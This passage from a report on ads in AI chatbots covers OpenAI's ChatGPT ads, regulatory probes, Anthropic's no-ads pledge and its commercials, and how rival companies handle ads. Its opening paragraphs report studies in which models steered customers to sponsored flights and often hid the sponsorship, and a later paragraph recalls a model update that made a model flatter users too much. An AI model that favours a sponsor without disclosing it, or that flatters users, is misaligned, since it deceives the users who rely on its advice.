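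Models also readily favor sponsors. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the flight-booking experiment mentioned earlier, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight in 64% of trials with customers who seemed well off and 49% of trials with those who seemed poorer.

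In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific flight with another airline. GPT-5.1 usually mentioned the sponsored flight anyway, and about 89% of those times it didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it even more often. Telling GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest tended to make it recommend the sponsored flight more, so an instruction to put the user first is not a dependable safeguard. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

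*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment on 12 models and found that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, this only helps users who suspect that they need to ask.

### OpenAI's evidence and the lesson from search

OpenAI reported on 26 March, six weeks into the US test, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that users rarely dismissed them, and that their relevance was improving. It gave no figures and didn't explain how it measured trust or say whether it compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. Low dismissal rates are ambiguous because people can ignore an ad without dismissing it. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026), published in August, also makes the relevance claim look less secure.

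The report is still mildly good news for OpenAI, because a sharp fall in trust would probably have shown up within six weeks, although the slow loss of trust that Hitzig predicts would not have.

The access argument has better support. Hitzig partly accepts it, agreeing that ads can stop the best AI from going only to those who can pay. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most of its panel would tolerate ads in exchange for free access, though they disliked ads that blurred into helpful information. However, ads may harm poorer users more if the income gap that Lurie and her colleagues found among simulated users also holds for real ones.

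OpenAI's best defence is that its ads resemble search ads more than social media ads. A search engine earns money when someone clicks a useful ad and leaves, and Google used to boast that it wanted people off its site as quickly as possible. Similarly, if a tent shop pays by the click, OpenAI might earn money from it by helping someone choose a tent, but not by keeping them in ChatGPT for an extra hour of small talk.

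A search business can also end up with usage targets, even if it doesn't need people to stay for hours. Emails released in the US antitrust case against Google show that in 2019 its head of search, Ben Gomes, worried that pressure to increase the number of searches was bringing his team too close to the money. Google has rejected the suggestion that it made search worse to sell ads.

OpenAI may also be shifting its focus away from idle chat. In July, Battelle (2026), in *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, pointed out that the company was putting paid tools for office work ahead of chat, and asked where its $100 billion of ads would go. If OpenAI's main business becomes selling software to companies, it has less reason to make ChatGPT addictive, though its ad target gives it more reason to do so.

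### What could hold OpenAI to its promises?

One of Hitzig's three proposed remedies is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI for work once done by employees pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. American telecom companies already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas, but that charge applies to every carrier. If only OpenAI imposed a surcharge, its business customers could move to a rival, so the remedy probably requires a law.

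Another option is a board of independent experts and users' representatives, with binding power over which conversations OpenAI can use for ads and what it must tell people. Hitzig cites German companies that give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards. This option would most directly address the risk that OpenAI weakens its promises over time, because the company could no longer rewrite its rules alone. None of OpenAI's five principles creates such a board.

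She also suggests putting users' data under a trust or cooperative, like the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA, whose members decide case by case whether researchers can use their records. ChatGPT's ad system picks ads in moments, so asking users' permission for each one would be impractical. A trust could more easily control the use of past chats and memories, while OpenAI matched ads to the current conversation.

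The NYU Stern Center wants regulators to ban paid influence over answers and to require independent audits and separate teams for optimizing ads and aligning models. Existing US law already makes OpenAI's promises partly enforceable. The FTC and the states can sue a company for deceiving consumers, so they could act if OpenAI secretly let advertisers influence answers. They would have a much weaker case if OpenAI openly changed its principles first.

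Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026 with questions about advertising in chatbots, including its effects on privacy and young people. The companies don't have to reply to a letter from one senator or change their products because of it, though the letter can put any answers they give on record.

State attorneys general have more power because they can subpoena OpenAI's records. New York served OpenAI with a subpoena in June on behalf of a coalition of states, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general. The subpoena demands documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI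 Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Those records could show whether ad revenue has influenced how OpenAI tunes ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it had banned advertising that targets children, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

By mid-October, eight states had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). In November, California sued over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*), and Oregon sued over child safety (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). The states could win these cases without resolving any question about ads.

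The European Union could require more openness. Its Digital Services Act puts the strictest duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Designation would require OpenAI to pay for yearly independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and keep a public archive of its ads. The archive would show outside researchers when ads ran, which they need to know to test ChatGPT's answers for bias, but it would not include ChatGPT's past answers.

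## How did Anthropic, Google and other rivals respond?

On 4 February 2026, five days before ads first appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep them out of its chatbot, Claude. It ruled out sponsored links beside a conversation, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for. It explained its reasons in a post titled *Claude is a space to think*.

### Anthropic's case against ads

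Anthropic argues that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and that this leaves conversations open to influence. It analysed conversations with Claude and found that an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gave no figure. Many others involved programming or difficult problems, where Anthropic thinks ads would feel out of place.

Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. A chatbot without ads would go through possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale are often compatible, but says users shouldn't have to wonder which aim produced the advice.

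The sleep example is most persuasive as an argument against ads that influence answers, which OpenAI says its ads don't do. Anthropic argues that even labelled ads in a separate box would reward it for getting people to use Claude longer and more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. That argument is weaker than it sounds because subscriptions also reward Anthropic for keeping people using Claude, and it already charges many business customers by how much they use its models.

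Anthropic has better evidence for its claim that nobody can yet predict well how a goal set in training will change a model's behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's model began flattering users too much after an update that combined several changes, none of them meant to have that effect. Anthropic also expects ads to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on them. In the first ten months of ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI added new formats and loosened its rule on health, which fits that prediction fairly well.

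Anthropic concedes that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". It also doesn't rule out a change, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach". That promise comes at the end of a passage about free access and cheaper plans, so it isn't clear whether "this approach" means the whole ban on ads.

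Anthropic could also make money from shopping without showing ads in Claude. It wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for people, provided the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. It doesn't mention commissions. If shops paid Anthropic a share of each sale, it would have a reason to steer people towards those shops. That would conflict with its stated wish that Claude's only incentive should be to give a helpful answer.

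### The Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic released four commercials on the same day in a campaign called "A Time and a Place". Two were for the Super Bowl that Sunday, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In each one, an actor plays a chatbot that answers a question and then shifts to a sales pitch.

Anthropic ran commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks a chatbot, played by a woman who looks like a therapist, how to communicate better with his mother. She gives him some ordinary advice and then recommends a dating site for meeting older women. In another, a young man asks a trainer how to get a six-pack quickly and gives his height, and the trainer recommends insoles that would make him taller.

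Anthropic softened the slogan before the game. The broadcast version said that there is a time and place for ads, and that conversations with AI should not be one of them. This is an opinion about where ads belong, which is easier to defend than a slogan that contrasted Claude with the rest of the industry.

Altman replied on X that night that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out what they showed. He also said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, according to PPC Land, and repeated OpenAI's argument that ads pay for access. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." According to Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic's 'Dishonest' and 'Authoritarian' Super Bowl Ads*, Altman also called Anthropic "authoritarian"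 and accused it of wanting to control what people do with AI. Fair or not, that accusation has no bearing on whether the commercials were accurate.

### Were the commercials dishonest?

Altman was right about the format. ChatGPT's ads launched as labelled boxes below the answer, so the commercials gave a misleading picture of what OpenAI was about to release. They never name ChatGPT, but OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks earlier, and most viewers who followed the news would have made the connection.

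Anthropic's commercials are more accurate as a prediction, and Anthropic seems to have meant them partly that way, since it argued that ads tend to spread. So far the prediction has not come true. In the commercial, a man asks about his mother, and the adviser he already trusts starts a sales pitch without warning. OpenAI has announced no ad format that works this way. The closest thing in ChatGPT is a Sponsored Agent, which is labeled and which a user can reach only by clicking an ad.

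Altman exaggerated as well. Claude had a free tier in February, and its cheapest paid plan cost $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus, so it was not only for the rich. He had a better point about scale. Neowin's *Anthropic commits to no-ads policy for Claude AI* noted that Claude's consumer audience was small next to the 800 million people a week then reported for ChatGPT. A company with far fewer free users can much more easily afford to serve them without ads. Altman gave no figures for the comparison with Texas, but the gap in size makes it plausible.

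### Did the campaign win users?

Claude gained users around the game. Data from the bank BNP Paribas, reported by CNBC, showed that visits to Claude's website rose by 6.5% and its daily users by 11%. The app-tracking company Appfigures estimated that Claude had 148,000 US downloads from the Sunday of the game through Tuesday, up from 112,000 over the previous three days. Appfigures also reported that the app climbed from 41st to 7th in Apple's US rankings.

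These figures don't isolate the effect of the commercials. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, days before the game, and Altman's angry reply had given the campaign a lot of free publicity. The download figures also compare different days of the week. BNP Paribas found that daily users rose by 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Google's Gemini over the same period, so some of Claude's increase may have come from a general rise in chatbot use.

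The percentages also make Claude's gain look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's 2.7% rise almost certainly brought in more people than Claude's 11% rise, since that only required ChatGPT to have more than about four times as many daily users as Claude. Claude was first in Apple's rankings by the end of February, but by then it was in the news for a dispute with the Pentagon, so the later rise is even weaker evidence that the commercials worked.

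Marketing commentators liked the campaign. Fortune (2026) quotes the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who thought OpenAI would struggle to answer a promise of no ads because it needed advertising to meet its growth projections. Mark Ritson, a marketing columnist, called the campaign the first effective brand strategy in AI. Both were judging the strategy, without evidence that it changed which chatbot people used.

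### What the promise costs Anthropic

Anthropic gives up very little by refusing ads. More than 80% of its revenue came from business customers by June, and over 1,000 of them were each spending more than $1 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

Suppose Claude had 100 million free weekly users, an invented number, and earned $2.50 a year from each, the rate implied by OpenAI's December figures. Ads would bring in $250 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and at that pace ads would add about half a percent to its annual revenue. Ads make up about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI hopes for far more. Anthropic's promise therefore fits both its principles and its business, so we can't infer from it what the company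 would do if the two conflicted.

Free users of Claude don't see ads, but in exchange they may face usage limits or get a smaller model. Anthropic said in February that it would keep investing in its smaller models so that the free version stayed at the "frontier of intelligence", and that it might offer cheaper plans and regional prices where there was demand. It didn't promise any particular amount of free use. OpenAI's argument about access is strongest here, since an ad-free chatbot with a low message limit may be less useful to someone who can't pay than one with ads and a higher limit.

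Anthropic went public in November. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that its prospectus, filed on 26 October, includes no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers. Rijo also notes that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. But nothing suggests that either has pushed it to sell ads.

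Anthropic's prospectus never mentions advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. It therefore apparently doesn't repeat the February promise or tell investors that the company might sell ads.

New shareholders would find it hard to make Anthropic drop its promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The founders and directors could still drop the promise themselves.

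### How other companies handle ads

By December 2026, the main chatbots had very different arrangements:

| Service | Where ads appear | Do chats affect which ads people see? | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (free and Go) | Mostly below answers | Yes | Subscriptions and business sales, with a growing share from ads |
| Claude | Nowhere | No ads | Business customers and subscriptions |
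| Gemini app | Nowhere yet | No ads yet | Subscriptions and Google's other businesses |
| Google AI Mode | Below or within answers | Yes | Google's ad business |
| Microsoft Copilot (consumer version) | Below answers | Yes | Microsoft's other businesses, plus ads |
| Meta AI | On Facebook and Instagram | Yes, in most countries | Meta's ad business |
| Perplexity | Nowhere since early 2026 | No ads | Subscriptions |

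Google is the most important rival here because it already has the advertisers. In December 2025 its head of global ads, Dan Taylor, denied a report that Google was briefing advertisers on ads in the Gemini app, and said there were "no current plans" for them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said much the same at Davos in January. He said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so fast, and suggested that "maybe they feel they need to make more revenue", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026).

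Hassabis had nothing against ads in general, and told Axios that they had funded much of the consumer internet (*DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, 2026). But he distinguished search, where people make clear what they want, from an assistant, which is supposed to work for its user. He said nobody had "a full answer" to how ads fit into an assistant.

Google's AI Mode weakens this distinction, because it has ads and people can ask it one question after another, much as they would in Gemini. By April, Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, believed that an ad format that worked in AI Mode "would transfer successfully" to the Gemini app, AdExchanger reported. He said Google was focusing on free use and subscriptions in Gemini for now, but that ads had always helped products reach billions of people, an argument OpenAI also makes.

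Google now seems to be preparing to put ads in Gemini. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a job listing for a DeepMind engineering director to build them, using models that infer from several messages what someone might want to buy. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that after the Bureau contacted Google, the job title changed from "GeminiApp Ads" to "GeminiApp Monetization", but the description stayed the same. According to the listing, paid content should be clearly distinguishable. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, adds that past chats could help choose the ads and that there is no launch date. The listing shows what Google wants to build, but the company could still decide not to release it.

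Google's ads can appear inside AI-written answers, while OpenAI puts ChatGPT's in a box below them. Google tells advertisers that their ads may appear "below and integrated into AI Mode responses". Ads can also appear within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of ordinary search results, and advertisers can't opt out, according to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*. Ads inside answers are closer to what Anthropic's commercials showed, although Google labels its ads.

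Google also draws on more personal data. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that an October change to the company's privacy policy lets information from Gmail, Photos and Drive shape the ads in AI Mode for people who have connected those apps. Google has its own version of Sponsored Agents, called Business Agent for Leads. It puts a company's chatbot inside an ad, so a student comparing universities, for example, can ask one of them questions directly.

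Microsoft put ads in a chatbot long before OpenAI did. Its Copilot has shown sponsored listings below answers since 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Google's eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*. Microsoft says these ads have a 153% higher click rate than ads in traditional search and improve the user's experience by 54%. Microsoft sells the ads, so outside figures would be more convincing. A high click rate could mean either that people find the ads useful or that they trust anything beside an AI's answer.

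Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on its other services, including Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would leave out sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and it did not introduce the change in the EU, Britain or South Korea at first. Elsewhere, people could avoid it only by not using Meta AI. A chatbot can therefore show no ads while its conversations are used to target ads on other services, so a promise about where ads appear means little unless the company also limits how it uses conversation data.

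In November 2024, Perplexity, an AI search company, began placing sponsored follow-up questions beside its answers. Its own AI, not the advertisers, answered those questions. It stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025 and had phased the ads out by February 2026. Its executives told the Financial Times that ads could make users doubt everything they read. Perplexity is the best evidence that a company can drop ads after introducing them, but its ads had earned very little, while OpenAI would have to give up an ad business with annualized revenue of $3 billion.
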